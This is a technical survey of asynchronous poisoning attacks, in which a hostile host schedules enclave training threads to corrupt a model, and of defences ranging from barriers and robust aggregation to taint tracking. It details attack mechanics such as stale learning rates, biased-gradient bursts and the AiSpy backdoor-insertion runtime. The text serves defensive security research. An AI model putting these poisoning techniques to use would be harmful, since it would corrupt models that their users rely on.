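In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. An asynchronous server merges updates as they arrive instead of waiting for the slowest client. Researchers are still working on how to secure this design. *Secure Asynchronous Federated Learning*, published as *SecureAFL* (2026), cites earlier robust methods such as Zeno++ and BASGD, and many papers on poisoning by malicious clients.

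Mo and colleagues point out that the server cannot normally verify whether a client trained as promised. Clients with TEEs could prove which code they ran, but this would not stop the operator of the server's host machine from holding back a genuine, encrypted update and delivering it near the end of training. If the server stops after a fixed number of updates, the operator can count messages to time the delivery.

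The adversary might not need page faults to find a biased update. In *Game of Threads*, workers drew biased batches by chance, but a client's whole dataset can be biased. For example, a hospital that mainly treats one disease will probably send updates that favour that diagnosis. An adversary that knows this only has to choose when the hospital's update arrives. The damage would depend on where the system applies the learning rate and whether it gives late updates less weight, as many systems do.

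### Confidential virtual machines

In a confidential virtual machine, the TEE includes a guest operating system, whose kernel assigns the training threads to virtual processors. The untrusted hypervisor assigns those virtual processors to physical ones. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists stronger protection for the guest's memory and processor registers, as well as tighter control over interrupts and page mappings. None of these protections forces the host to run a virtual processor.

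When the host pauses a virtual processor, the thread running on it stops too. The guest's kernel can move threads that are waiting to run to another virtual processor, but it cannot move the stopped thread, because the thread's current register values are part of the paused processor's saved state. The host can therefore probably stop a single worker if there are as many workers as virtual processors.

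Pausing a virtual processor for several hours could hang the whole guest. Virtual processors regularly interrupt each other, for instance to discard outdated address translations, and sometimes wait for a reply. A paused processor can't reply, so others can get stuck. In a typical configuration, Linux also reports a stalled processor within about half a minute.

Slowing the virtual processor down might work better. Because each worker in the PyTorch code counts its own epochs, a worker running at less than 150/350 (about 43%) of the others' speed would still have a learning rate of 0.1 when the others finish. Its virtual processor could still handle interrupts. But the guest might move the worker to a faster virtual processor, unless the program ties each worker to a particular one.

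The end of training would then be harder for the adversary, because the host cannot terminate the worker after its last malicious update. Only the guest's kernel can terminate a process inside a confidential virtual machine. If the main program waits for every worker, the slow one eventually lowers its learning rate and repairs much of the damage. The host can shut down the whole virtual machine, but then the user receives no model unless she uses a copy the program saved earlier. A program that stops after a fixed total number of updates would be more vulnerable, because it could finish while the slow worker still has the old rate.

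Forged interrupts might give the host more control. In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) showed that a hypervisor can break the confidentiality and integrity of confidential virtual machines by injecting non-timer interrupts. An adversary might use such a flaw to terminate a worker, but this would go beyond scheduling, and the adversary might then have more direct ways to damage the model. Huang and colleagues assume that the kernel filters out forged interrupts.

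Finding biased batches would also take more work in a confidential virtual machine. There, the guest's kernel places the images in memory, so the hypervisor would first have to locate them by observing page accesses. In the SGX prototype, the operating system already had their addresses.

The host can also pause an entire virtual machine when moving it to another computer. Intel's TDX supports such moves, and Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, reviewed the feature for Google in collaboration with Intel. If all workers run in the same virtual machine, a move delays them together, so none becomes stale relative to the others.

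Most of these obstacles disappear if each worker has its own confidential virtual machine. The host can then pause a worker's entire virtual machine for hours without leaving other virtual processors waiting for a reply. It can also shut that machine down right after a malicious update, and training will continue if the system tolerates failed workers. Chiron uses a similar arrangement with enclaves. Of the arrangements considered here, this one probably comes closest to the conditions of the original attack, although a parameter server that holds the learning rate would still prevent attacks that need an old learning rate.

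### Confidential GPUs

Confidential GPUs extend this protection to the hardware where most training runs. NVIDIA introduced the feature commercially with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 from 2022. Wang and Oswald explain that most GPU TEEs rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver, the software that sends work to the GPU.

If the driver runs in a confidential virtual machine, the host can delay it by pausing that machine's virtual processors. The GPU then receives its next task late, but the host does not directly schedule the threads within a task. In synchronous training, such a delay only slows the run. If several workers train asynchronously, each with its own virtual machine and GPU, the host could delay one of them just as it could without GPUs.

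## Defences that change or check the training algorithm

The user cannot prevent the host from pausing her threads, but she can choose a training program whose result depends less on when they run. In 2020, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reviewed existing defences and found that these did not block every known variant of the attack. A defence may stop the indiscriminate and focused attacks, which bring back an outdated learning rate, but not the combined attack, which applies many outdated gradients together.

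### Barriers

A barrier is a point in the program that no worker may pass until all the others have reached it. For training in shared memory, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend coarse synchronisation, for example a barrier at the end of every epoch. If the host pauses a worker in epoch 3, the others stop at the end of epoch 3, and the learning rate stays at 0.1 until the worker returns. No worker can carry an old rate into a later stage, so the indiscriminate and focused attacks both fail. Barriers at the two points where the rate drops would be enough to prevent this carry-over. Fast workers have to wait for the slowest one, but this matters little if they run at similar speeds.

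However, the program must keep waiting. Large systems tolerate failed workers, and a barrier that drops an unresponsive worker after a timeout lets the others continue. The dropped worker can then return with its old rate, unless the program rejects its updates.

The combined attack fits within one epoch. With batches of 32, each worker draws about five batches per epoch that contain nine or more images of a given label, so the host can collect what it needs between two barriers.

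A stricter rule might help, under which the program releases the model only if every worker has completed all its epochs. The host then could not end a worker right after a malicious update, and a worker with an old learning rate would repair much of its damage over its remaining epochs. After a combined attack, the workers would typically have hundreds of ordinary batches left. Nobody seems to have tested this rule, and if a single worker crashed, the user would lose all the work since her last checkpoint.

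### The learning rate on a parameter server

In many distributed systems, workers send unscaled gradients to a parameter server, which multiplies them by the current learning rate. A paused worker therefore cannot apply an outdated learning rate when it resumes. The host could pause the server instead, but that would stop the whole training run.

Chiron lacks this protection even though it has a parameter server. Its training enclaves apply the learning rate themselves and send the resulting changes to the server, which only has to add them up. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, this keeps the server's workload low but leaves Chiron open to all three attacks. Applying the learning rate on the server instead would add one multiplication per parameter to each update.

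Large systems often divide the parameters among several servers. If each server keeps its own copy of the learning rate, the host could pause one server while the others continue, and the paused server could later apply an old rate to its part of the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues leave this possibility for future work. They also think that peer-to-peer systems, which have no server, are vulnerable to attacks that use an old rate.

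Within a single enclave, the workers could read the rate from one shared variable. The host can still pause a worker after it has read the rate but before it applies its update. This allows only one bad update per worker, but that is enough for the focused attack. The program can prevent this by holding a lock while it reads the rate and applies the update.

The combined attack uses the current learning rate throughout, so it doesn't matter where the program stores it.

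### Limits on staleness

A server can also reject gradients that are too old. In *Ringmaster ASGD* (Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik, 2025), the server applies a gradient only if its delay (the number of updates since the worker read the model) is below a threshold R. Otherwise, it ignores the gradient and has the worker start again from the current model. With R = 1, the method becomes ordinary sequential training. *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) restates the method with the same rule.

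The threshold is meant to speed up training, and it does not by itself stop attacks that use an old learning rate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make this point about a 2018 scheme that restarts a worker's step once the other workers have made more than P updates. The restarted worker computes a fresh gradient but still multiplies it by the old learning rate, 0.1. Ringmaster avoids this problem only because its server sets the step size.

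The threshold limits the size of the burst in the combined attack. The delays in a burst of N gradients run from 0 to N − 1, so the server applies only R of the gradients, and the combined learning rate is R·α instead of N·α. In the steep valley from the earlier examples, with λ = 200 and α = 0.001, a burst moves the model further from the minimum only if R is above 10.

Such a low threshold wastes computation. With 100 equally fast workers, an ordinary update has a delay of 99, so a server with R = 10 would throw away about nine gradients in ten.

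The order in which a worker reads the model and draws its batch also matters. In the PyTorch code, the worker draws the batch first. The delay is counted only from when it reads the model, so the host can hold workers on biased batches for as long as it likes. In Ringmaster, a worker receives the model first, so a biased gradient expires after R updates, and in that time the host sees only about N + R batches. With 100 workers and R = 100, that makes about 200 batches, of which on average fewer than one would contain nine or more target images out of 32, so the host could hardly assemble a burst.

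However, discarding old gradients gives the host a new power to get rid of batches it does not want. With 100 workers and R = 10, the host can wait until every worker holds a gradient for the same state, then let through the ten gradients whose batches contain the most images with the target label. The other 90 gradients expire, those workers draw new batches, and the host selects again. With batches of 32, about 20% of the images in the accepted batches would carry the target label instead of 10%, for as long as the host continues.

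Maranjyan and colleagues allow worker speeds to change chaotically, but they assume unbiased gradients, and a host that selects gradients by label violates that assumption. The wasted work might not look suspicious, since an honest machine with the same threshold would waste about as much. The program could make each worker keep its batch after a rejection, but then the host could again take its time collecting biased batches. No published experiment shows how far this kind of selection would shift a model's predictions.

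### Training in a fixed order

*CYCLADES* (Pan, Lam and colleagues, 2016) removed the dependence on timing altogether. The program draws B updates at a time and finds which ones touch the same parameters. Updates that share a parameter, directly or through a chain of other updates, form a conflict group. Each group goes to a single processor core, which applies the updates in the order a sequential program would use. Different groups share no parameters, so the order in which the cores run doesn't affect the result. Once all the cores have finished, the program moves on to the next B updates.

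The result is the same as that of a sequential run with the same random draws, so a hostile scheduler can delay training but cannot change the model. This rules out all three attacks and any other that works through scheduling alone.

The method is fast only on sparse data. Pan and colleagues set

B = (1 − ε)·n/Δ

where n is the number of possible updates, Δ is the largest number of other updates that any one of them conflicts with, and ε is a safety margin between 0 and 1. With this choice, the largest conflict group grows only in proportion to log n/ε². In matrix completion, which predicts the missing entries of a table, each update touches only the parameters for one row and one column. For a table with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, n is 100 million and Δ is at most about 20,000. With ε = 0.5, the program can process 2,500 updates at a time.

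In a neural network, nearly every example changes nearly every parameter, so Δ is almost as large as n and B is about 1. The program still gives the right result, but only one core has work to do. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore rule out Cyclades as a defence for neural networks. On sufficiently sparse problems, Cyclades does not slow training. Pan and colleagues measured speeds up to 40% higher than with HOGWILD!, partly because each core keeps returning to the same part of memory.

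### Hiding the contents of a batch

The focused and combined attacks both need batches with many images of one label, and the host finds them by watching which images a worker reads. The program can hide which images are read with an oblivious shuffle, which puts the data into a secret random order through a sequence of memory accesses that does not depend on that order. The host still sees which positions a worker reads but no longer knows which image each position holds. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that a new random list of indices would not be enough, because the images would stay in positions the host already knows.

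Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect a huge overhead from an oblivious sort, which they say takes n log² n swaps for n items. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 12 million swaps for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. For a million images of 150 KB each, it is about 400 million swaps, which touch some 120 terabytes of data.

One shuffle before training may be enough if the order stays secret, and its overhead would be spread over hundreds of epochs. The user could also shuffle the data on her own computer before encrypting and uploading it, but she would then have to upload any public data too, instead of letting the host supply its own copy.

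Shuffling does nothing against the indiscriminate attack, which works with any batch. It also fails if the host can learn the labels another way, for instance by watching how the program looks up each image's label when it computes the loss. T-SGX, a compiler-based defence against page-fault attacks, targets the spying itself and belongs with the defences against interruptions.

### Robust aggregation

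A large literature deals with Byzantine workers, which send wrong gradients through faults or malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a server cannot tolerate even one Byzantine worker if it averages the workers' gradients or combines them linearly in any other way. That worker can send a vector that cancels the others' contributions and adds its own.

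Their alternative, Krum, picks the one gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a slightly adapted version. From n gradients x₁, …, xₙ, of which up to f may be bad, the server selects the gradient with index

k* = argmin_j Σ_{i ∈ N_j} ‖x_j − x_i‖²

where N_j contains the n − f gradients nearest to x_j.

Suppose f is 1 and five workers send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100. The last value is the kind of update that an old learning rate produces. Averaging them gives 20.8. Krum gives 1.0, because the squared distances from 1.0 to its four nearest values (counting itself) sum to 0.02, while those from 100 sum to more than 29,000.

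If three of the five workers send 100 and two send 1.0, with f at its maximum of 2, each 100 has three nearest values at distance zero, so Krum selects 100. The adapted rule therefore requires f < n/2. The original requires a slightly stricter condition, f < (n − 2)/2, according to *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022).

No rule can remove this limit, and the guarantee weakens as the number of bad workers approaches it. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses a constant κ to bound the squared error of the result relative to the spread of the honest gradients. If b of the n workers are bad, κ is at least b/(n − 2b) for any rule. With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 if 10 are bad and 24.5 if 49 are. Krum is also slow with many workers, since its running time grows with n²·(d + log n) for a model with d parameters.

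A hostile operating system breaks the assumption behind all these limits because it schedules every worker. It can delay different workers at different times, or all of them at once, as in the combined attack. It can also hold back the workers that are on time so that only late gradients reach the server. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues reject Byzantine defences for this reason.

In another respect, these defences allow for much worse behaviour than this attack can produce. A Byzantine worker can send anything, while a delayed worker in an enclave sends only genuine gradients computed by the attested code. If the analysis counts delayed workers as Byzantine, there may be more of them than the defence can tolerate. If it counts them as honest, it has to assume that their delays are independent of their data, and the host can violate that assumption too.

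### Byzantine-robust asynchronous schemes

Krum compares gradients that all come from the same state of the model. Asynchronous training has no rounds that produce such gradients, so researchers have developed separate schemes for it. In most of these schemes the server sets the step size, which rules out attacks that use an old learning rate, but the combined attack is harder to stop.

Kardam (2018) compares the change in a worker's gradients to the change in the model. *Zeno++* (2019) notes that Kardam needs bounded delays and fewer than a third of the workers to be Byzantine. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (2020) tested Kardam on CIFAR-10 with workers that sent misleading gradients. Under one of the attacks, Kardam filtered out about the same share of honest gradients as of misleading ones and failed to converge. A genuine gradient that arrives late would probably be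 even harder for Kardam to detect.

The same paper proposes BASGD, which collects incoming gradients in several buffers, averages within each buffer and combines the buffers with a robust rule. The server takes a step only when every buffer holds at least one gradient. With ten buffers, 100 simultaneous gradients can cause at most ten steps instead of 100. This should weaken the combined attack considerably, even if every worker takes part, because averaging shrinks the burst whether or not the server detects any bad gradients. The drawback is that training becomes more synchronous.

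Zeno++ checks each gradient using a trusted dataset on the server, and needs neither an honest majority nor bounded delays. A server in an enclave has such data because the user supplied the training set, which answers critics' objection that servers rarely do. Near the end of training, a reference gradient from a balanced sample would pull the model back as soon as a few biased updates had moved it, and the server could reject later updates that oppose this gradient. This looks promising, but nobody seems to have tried it against a hostile scheduler. The reference gradients take extra computation and must be recent. If a separate thread computes them, the host can delay that thread too.

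Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, observed that the number of bad workers means little in asynchronous training, because fast workers contribute more updates than slow ones. They therefore limit the share of bad updates instead, and weight each worker's latest contribution by the number of updates it has made. In practice, this would give little weight to a worker that was inactive for most of the run. But their proof, which covers convex problems, assumes that fewer than half of all updates are bad at any time, that no worker's delay exceeds a fixed multiple of its minimum, and that delays do not depend on the data. The host can break each of these assumptions. In the combined attack, all the workers can also have similar weights and hold biased gradients at the same time.

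The newest scheme drops the limits on delays and on the share of bad updates. Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*, present Throttle, which divides training into rounds. In each round, the server gives a worker's first gradient a weight of 1/n, its second a weight of 1/q, its third 1/q², and so on, with q > 1. A worker's total influence on a round is therefore at most

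1/n + 1/(q − 1)

The round ends when every worker has delivered at least one gradient. The server then discards all unfinished work and restarts every worker from the same state.

This design deals with the simplest form of the combined attack. If all n workers compute their first gradients at the start of a round and deliver them together, the weights add up to 1, so the burst moves the model no further than one ordinary step. If the host never releases a worker, the round stays open and the weights of the others' updates shrink towards zero, so training slows to a stop with little damage to the model.

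The host could still choose which later gradients arrive before the restart. With 40 workers and q = 1.1, it might let through second gradients from only four workers, choosing the gradients computed from the most target images. Their weights would total about 3.6, compared with 1 for all the first gradients combined. A larger q would reduce this influence but also bring the method closer to synchronous training.

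Otsuka and colleagues tested Throttle on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. It performed well when the Byzantine workers sent up to 94% of all updates. Under the known Empire attack, its accuracy was only about 60%, compared with 96% for a version of BASGD with momentum. They did not test a scheduler that delays honest workers according to their data. Their proof does not cover such a scheduler either, because it requires an honest majority and unbiased gradients.

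Other recent work considers late data or untrusted hosts, but not in this combination. *LATTEO* (2025) uses TEEs in asynchronous federated learning, but assumes an adversary that follows the training algorithm and only tries to reconstruct private data. *SENTINEL* (2026), on decentralised training, includes a delay attack in which a malicious participant passes on a value from k steps earlier, which an honest worker in an enclave would never do on its own.

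The schemes of 2025 and 2026 improve on the situation in 2020, and some would make a burst of outdated gradients much less harmful. But none has a guarantee against a host that chooses delays according to what is in each batch.

### Recomputing gradients after the fact

The user could check for bad updates later instead of preventing them. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) describes such a check for training on an untrusted GPU. The enclave picks each minibatch, and the GPU computes the gradient. The enclave then clips the gradient to a narrow range and updates the model. It also selects some steps at random, saves what it needs to repeat them, and later recomputes their gradients. If a recomputed gradient does not match the GPU's, the enclave does not sign the finished model.

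Let T be the number of training steps, p_c the share of steps that the attacker corrupts, and p_i the required probability of catching the attacker. The enclave then has to check each step with a probability of at least

p_v = (1/T)·(log(1 − p_i)/log(1 − p_c) − 1)

If 50 of a million steps are corrupted, a 99.9% chance of detection requires a p_v of about 0.14. Clipping matters because a single unclipped gradient could do all the damage in one step, and the enclave would probably not check that step. With clipping, an attacker has to corrupt many steps. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that their system runs 2 to 20 times as fast as training entirely inside the TEE.

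GOAT trains sequentially, so a host that delays the GPU only delays the next step. The word "asynchronous" in its full title refers to checks that run while training continues. If a developer added the same check to asynchronous training, it would not catch a stale gradient. Suppose a worker reads state θ(s), computes g(θ(s)) on its batch, and sleeps until the model has reached θ(t). The enclave later loads θ(s) and the same batch, recomputes the gradient, and gets exactly the same result. The update passes because the check establishes only that the gradient is correct for the state the worker read, not that this state was recent when the update arrived.

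All three attacks would pass for the same reason. Even a learning-rate check based on the worker's own epoch count would find nothing wrong, since 0.1 is the correct rate for a worker in its first epoch. A biased batch is also a legitimate random draw. Clipping would help more than the check because it would limit how far one late update can move the model, but a worker with tens of thousands of late updates could still do a lot of damage.

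The enclave could also log the order of events. For each update, it would record the worker, the batch, the learning rate, and the counter values at which the worker read and wrote the model. The counters are inside the enclave, so the log needs no trusted clock. If eight workers each ran 350 epochs of 1,563 batches, a log with 32 bytes per update would take about 140 MB.

A full replay from this log would repeat the whole computation and reproduce even a poisoned model exactly. A match would prove only that the enclave had followed the order in the log. Inspecting the log would be more useful, because it would show long delays, outdated learning rates and workers that stopped early. The user could then reject the model or train again from a saved state. She would still have to decide how much delay is too much, and a program given that limit could enforce it during training.

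Checking a sample of steps takes less computation than a full replay, but it requires saved copies of the model. A ResNet-18 takes up about 43 MB, so saving it before each of those 4.4 million updates would require nearly 190 terabytes. In HOGWILD!-style code, a worker may also read some parameters before another worker's update and the rest after it, in which case no single saved state matches what it read. An exact log would have to record the order of reads and writes for each parameter. Alternatively, the program could lock the model during reads and writes, which would slow it somewhat.

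### A malicious training runtime

Recomputing gradients works better against an attack that changes the gradients themselves. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built AiSpy, a malicious extension to ONNX Runtime, which is software that runs and trains machine-learning models. Developers routinely install extensions to ONNX Runtime to speed up training. AiSpy reads and alters gradients after the program has computed them and before it updates the model.

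In AiSpy's main attack on integrity, an accomplice adds a few images with a hidden mark to the training data. AiSpy detects the mark, repeatedly inserts these images into later batches, and multiplies the resulting gradients by five. With one poisoned image in CIFAR-10, a simple backdoor worked on 0.3% of test images without AiSpy and on 97.2% with it.

AiSpy runs inside software that the user trusts. If the user trains in an enclave whose measurement covers the runtime and all its extensions, attestation will expose any unexpected extension. Rahaman and colleagues recommend signed packages, reproducible builds and attestation of the runtime. They note that these measures do not restrict what approved code does once loaded, so a user who approves a malicious extension still gets a valid attestation for it. They therefore also suggest access rules for extensions, and repeating a sample of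 training steps on an independent system to compare the results. The comparison has to tolerate small numerical differences between systems without missing attacks.

Asynchronous poisoning passes both kinds of check because the runtime is the one the user approved and every gradient is correct. The measurement does not cover the host's scheduler, which is outside the enclave. Including the scheduler in the measurement would bring the operating system back into the trusted computing base.

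### The defences compared

Nobody seems to have published a test of the attack against any of these defences. The entries below are based on how each defence works, and "no effect" means the attack would still succeed.

| Defence | Indiscriminate attack | Focused attack | Combined attack | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier after every epoch | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | Workers wait for the slowest |
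| Model released only if all workers finish | Probably stops it | Probably stops it | Probably weakens it | A crashed worker interrupts the run |
| Learning rate on one parameter server | Stops it | Stops it | No effect | One multiplication per parameter and update |
| Staleness limit, learning rate kept by workers | No effect | No effect | Weakens it if R is small | Discarded work, which the host can influence |
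| Cyclades | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Needs sparse data to be fast |
| Oblivious shuffling | No effect | Leaves only the indiscriminate attack | Largely stops it | About n log² n swaps |
| BASGD | Stops it | Stops it | Weakens it | More synchronous training |
| Dahan and Levy's weighted aggregation | Stops it | Stops it | Little effect if most workers take part | Assumes delays unrelated to the data |
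| Throttle | Stops it | Stops it | Weakens it, more so for large q | One paused worker can stall training |
| Random recomputation, as in GOAT | No effect | No effect | No effect | Repeats a share of the training steps |
| Log of the update order | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it if the user looks for bursts | Locks or a very detailed log |
| Attestation of the training runtime | No effect | No effect | No effect | Covers only software inside the TEE |

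## Taint tracking on enclave interfaces and what it misses

A developer can control what crosses the enclave's boundary instead of changing the training program. Taint tracking marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program to see what it reaches. Information flow control labels data and threads and allows only the flows the labels permit. Both methods can stop attacks in which the host passes something harmful into an enclave or gets something secret out, but they miss attacks in which the host only pauses a thread, because pausing a thread does neither.

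In their survey, Mo and colleagues mention asynchronous poisoning while discussing vulnerable interactions between enclaves and the outside world. In the next sentence they turn to Civet, which uses taint tracking at enclave interfaces, and they criticise it for covering only one language and not separating privileges properly. They then cite Sirius, which Tarkhani, a co-author of the survey, had built with a colleague, as evidence that such attacks call for fundamental changes to operating systems. They do not explain how either system would deal with a hostile scheduler.

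### Explicit flows, implicit flows and timing

Suppose a careless training program lets the host supply the learning rate:

```
rate  = read_from_host()
step  = rate * gradient
model = model - step
```

The first line is a source, where untrusted data enters the program, so the tracker marks `rate` as tainted. The second line computes `step` from a tainted value, so the taint spreads to `step`, which is called propagation. The third line would change the model, which the developer has declared a sink, meaning that tainted data must not reach it. The tracker stops the program there or reports the line.

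In this example the program computes each value directly from the one before, which makes the flow explicit. The host can also influence a value through a choice the program makes:

```
if host_flag == 1:
    rate = 0.1
else:
    rate = 0.001
```

Both possible values of `rate` are constants in the attested code, and no line copies `host_flag` into `rate`. A tracker that follows only data would therefore leave `rate` untainted, although the host chose its value through `host_flag`. To catch such an implicit flow, the tracker must also taint any variable the program assigns in a branch that depends on tainted data. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld distinguish tainting, which tracks only data flows, from full information flow control, which also tracks control flows.

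Asynchronous poisoning uses neither route. Here is a simplified worker:

```
batch = draw_batch()
theta = copy(model)
g     = gradient(theta, batch)
# the host pauses the worker here
model = model - rate * g
```

Neither kind of tracker would mark anything in this code, because the host supplies no value and no branch depends on one. The comment marks a pause, which corresponds to no instruction in the program. The pause matters only because other workers change `model` between the second line and the last.

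A tracker can run in software or in the processor. Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026), in *KingsGuard*, built one into a RISC-V processor. Their design keeps one taint bit for every 64-bit word of memory, so a 4 KB page needs 64 bytes of taint bits. Each register has a taint bit too. When an instruction combines two registers, the processor computes the taint of the result as

t(result) = t(first operand) OR t(second operand)

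and the result is tainted if either operand was. The tracking slowed programs by 5.69% on average and took up 10.8% more hardware area.

Taint tracking can protect either integrity or secrecy. To protect integrity, a developer treats the host as the source and sensitive places inside the enclave as the sinks, as in the learning-rate example. To protect secrecy, she treats the enclave's secrets as the source and the outside world as the sink. Asynchronous poisoning is an attack on integrity, but several of the best-known taint-tracking systems for enclaves track the flow of secrets.

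### Corrupted floating-point settings

One integrity attack that taint tracking can cover works through the processor's floating-point settings. *A Tale of Two Worlds* describes TEEs as providing fairly coarse memory isolation in hardware and leaving much of the remaining protection to the enclave developer. For example, SGX saves and clears the processor's registers when an interrupt stops an enclave, but when the host makes an ordinary call into the enclave, software inside has to put the registers into a safe state. Most developers leave this to a shielding runtime, a layer of code that runs before their own.

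In *Faulty Point Unit*, Alder, Van Bulck and colleagues (2022) examined seven shielding runtimes for SGX and found that five, including Intel's and Microsoft's, did not properly reset the floating-point settings. A runtime for RISC-V enclaves had the same flaw, while one for ARM's TrustZone handled the settings correctly. The attack needs no control over the operating system, because a host program can change the settings with a single unprivileged instruction and then call the enclave.

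The most exposed component is the x87 unit, the older of two floating-point units in Intel processors. Its control word sets its precision and rounding. Alder and colleagues had an enclave multiply 2.1 by 3.4. With the normal settings, it returned 7.14 with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶. After the host switched the unit to single precision, the enclave returned 7.13999987, with an error about a billion times larger. The host could also leave the unit's registers marked as occupied, which made the result "not a number", and that value silently spread to later calculations.

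Alder and colleagues report that reduced precision made an image-recognition network inside an enclave persistently misclassify images. Many neural networks run well in single precision, so the damage presumably depends on how the particular code computes its intermediate results. The attack mainly concerns older software, because compilers for 64-bit programs normally use the newer SSE unit instead of x87. The host can change SSE's rounding but cannot lower its precision. In some tests, Alder and colleagues told the compiler to use x87 more than it otherwise would.

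The same flaw can expose secrets. If an enclave multiplies an input by a secret weight, the host can enable floating-point exceptions and narrow down the weight by choosing inputs and observing which ones raise an exception. But Alder and colleagues emphasize attacks that only make the result wrong, as asynchronous poisoning does.

The two attacks are very different for a taint tracker. The control word is a value the host chose, so a tracker can mark it on entry and report every calculation that depends on it, if the tracker counts the control word as an input to those calculations. The OR rule above covers only the two operands, so a tracker using it would miss this dependence.

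Analysis tools look for flaws of this general kind before an enclave is deployed. Pandora, published in 2024 by a group that includes several of the same researchers, executes the exact enclave binary with symbols in place of host-controlled values. It reports where such a value can do harm, for instance where the enclave uses an unchecked pointer from the host. Pandora found 200 new and 69 known vulnerable code locations across 11 SGX runtimes.

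A developer can repair the floating-point flaw by resetting the settings on every entry to the enclave. The enclave then computes with the standard values, which breaks the flow of host-controlled settings into the computation. An earlier patch in two runtimes was incomplete because it still let the host turn x87 results into "not a number". Intel, Microsoft and the maintainers of the other affected production runtimes have since adopted fuller fixes. There is no comparable place to repair the effect of a pause, because the paused worker resumes with exactly the register values it had before.

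### Keeping secrets inside the enclave

*Civet* (Tsai, Son and colleagues) describes a way to split a Java program so that only its sensitive classes run inside an enclave. Civet taints data that arrive over a secure channel, objects that the trusted code creates, and everything derived from them. The sink is the function that packs up objects to return them to the host. Civet blocks tainted objects there unless the developer has named a method, such as encryption, that makes them safe to release.

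Civet always tracks explicit flows. It tracks implicit flows only if the developer enables this, because doing so adds considerably more overhead. On a data-processing job, running part of the program in an enclave added 16–22% to the running time without taint tracking and 70–80% with it.

Civet also checks the inputs to the enclave. In Java, a host could replace an expected object with one of a related type that behaves differently, such as a stream that reads a secret file instead of a web request. Civet analyses the original program to find which types could occur at each position in an input, and rejects all others. This works because the original program never produced the malicious combinations. The same approach would not work for thread schedules. The original training program allowed threads to run in any order, so a list of its possible schedules would include the poisoned ones.

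KingsGuard protects secrets against bugs in the enclave's own code. If the enclave tries to write tainted data to memory outside, the processor writes zeros instead, unless the program arrived at that point by an approved path. To recognise the path, the processor keeps a running hash of the program's jumps:

H(i) = hash(H(i−1), s(i), t(i))

where s(i) is the address the program jumped from and t(i) the address it jumped to. The developer computes the hashes of all legitimate paths in advance and adds them to the program. If a bug diverts the program, the hash differs and the data stay inside.

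A model trained on secret data would be tainted, so the developer would have to approve a path for its release. A poisoned model would leave by the same path. The hash includes each loop only once, however many times it runs, so it would not reveal that a worker stopped after three epochs instead of 350. It also doesn't record pauses. A matching hash would show that the right code released the model, but the user could not learn from it anything about the schedule that produced the model.

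Allaqband and colleagues list AsyncShock, the earlier attack that used scheduling to exploit synchronisation bugs, among those KingsGuard can prevent. The host can still force the race between two threads, but under KingsGuard the secret that the enclave then copies out arrives as zeros. Asynchronous poisoning has no such leak to block, because it damages the model inside the enclave and the user wants the enclave to release the model. KingsGuard also leaves the operating system in control of scheduling and paging, and both KingsGuard and Civet exclude denial of service by the host from the attacks they address.

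KingsGuard's secrecy tracking gives only limited protection against the spying that helps the host find biased batches. A developer could mark the random index that selects each image as secret, which would taint every address computed from it. But KingsGuard checks a tainted address only if it points outside the enclave, in which case it replaces it with one fixed address.

In Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' storage design, the images are stored outside the enclave, each with a signed hash. KingsGuard would send the worker to the same wrong location every time, so the hash check would fail and training would stop. If the images are stored inside the enclave, KingsGuard's rule does not apply, and the operating system can still see which pages the worker accesses. An oblivious shuffle handles this leak better than either arrangement.

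### Labels on threads, calls and memory

Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy (2020), in *Sirius*, apply information flow control to a whole machine. Sirius gives each thread, file and region of shared memory two labels: a secrecy label S and an integrity label I. Each label is a set of tags. Information may flow from a to b only if

S(a) ⊆ S(b) and I(b) ⊆ I(a)

The first condition keeps secrets from reaching places that lack their tags. The second keeps unreliable sources from influencing things that require reliable ones.

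Suppose a training enclave has the secrecy tag "data" and the integrity tag "trainer". An untagged network connection cannot receive anything from the enclave, because {data} is not a subset of the empty set. An untagged rogue host thread cannot send anything to the enclave, because {trainer} is not a subset of the empty set either, but a host thread with the tag "trainer" can.

Real programs need exceptions, so a thread can hold privileges over certain tags. It may, for instance, have permission to remove a tag from a secrecy label, which is declassification, or to add one to an integrity label, which is endorsement. Write D for the tags over which a thread has full control. A host thread p may then call an enclave thread e if

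S(p) − D(p) ⊆ S(e) ∪ D(e) and I(e) − D(e) ⊆ I(p) ∪ D(p)

A security monitor, which runs at the processor's highest privilege level, checks this for every call between the host and an enclave. It drops forbidden calls, and the kernel kills the thread that made them. Sirius also divides a program's memory into compartments, so two threads of the same process can have different access to it. This makes it effective against attackers who take over one thread of a host application, a common starting point for COIN attacks. But all the conditions compare sets of tags, so delaying a call by three hours doesn't change whether it satisfies them.

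To run machine-learning training on Sirius, Tarkhani and Madhavapeddy adapted DarkneTZ, a framework for TrustZone enclaves, by changing 318 lines of code. They trained an AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-100, with four of the model's convolutional layers outside the enclave and one inside. Training was about 4% slower than without any enclave and about 8% faster than with the TrustZone software that Sirius extends. The experiment did not include an attack on the training.

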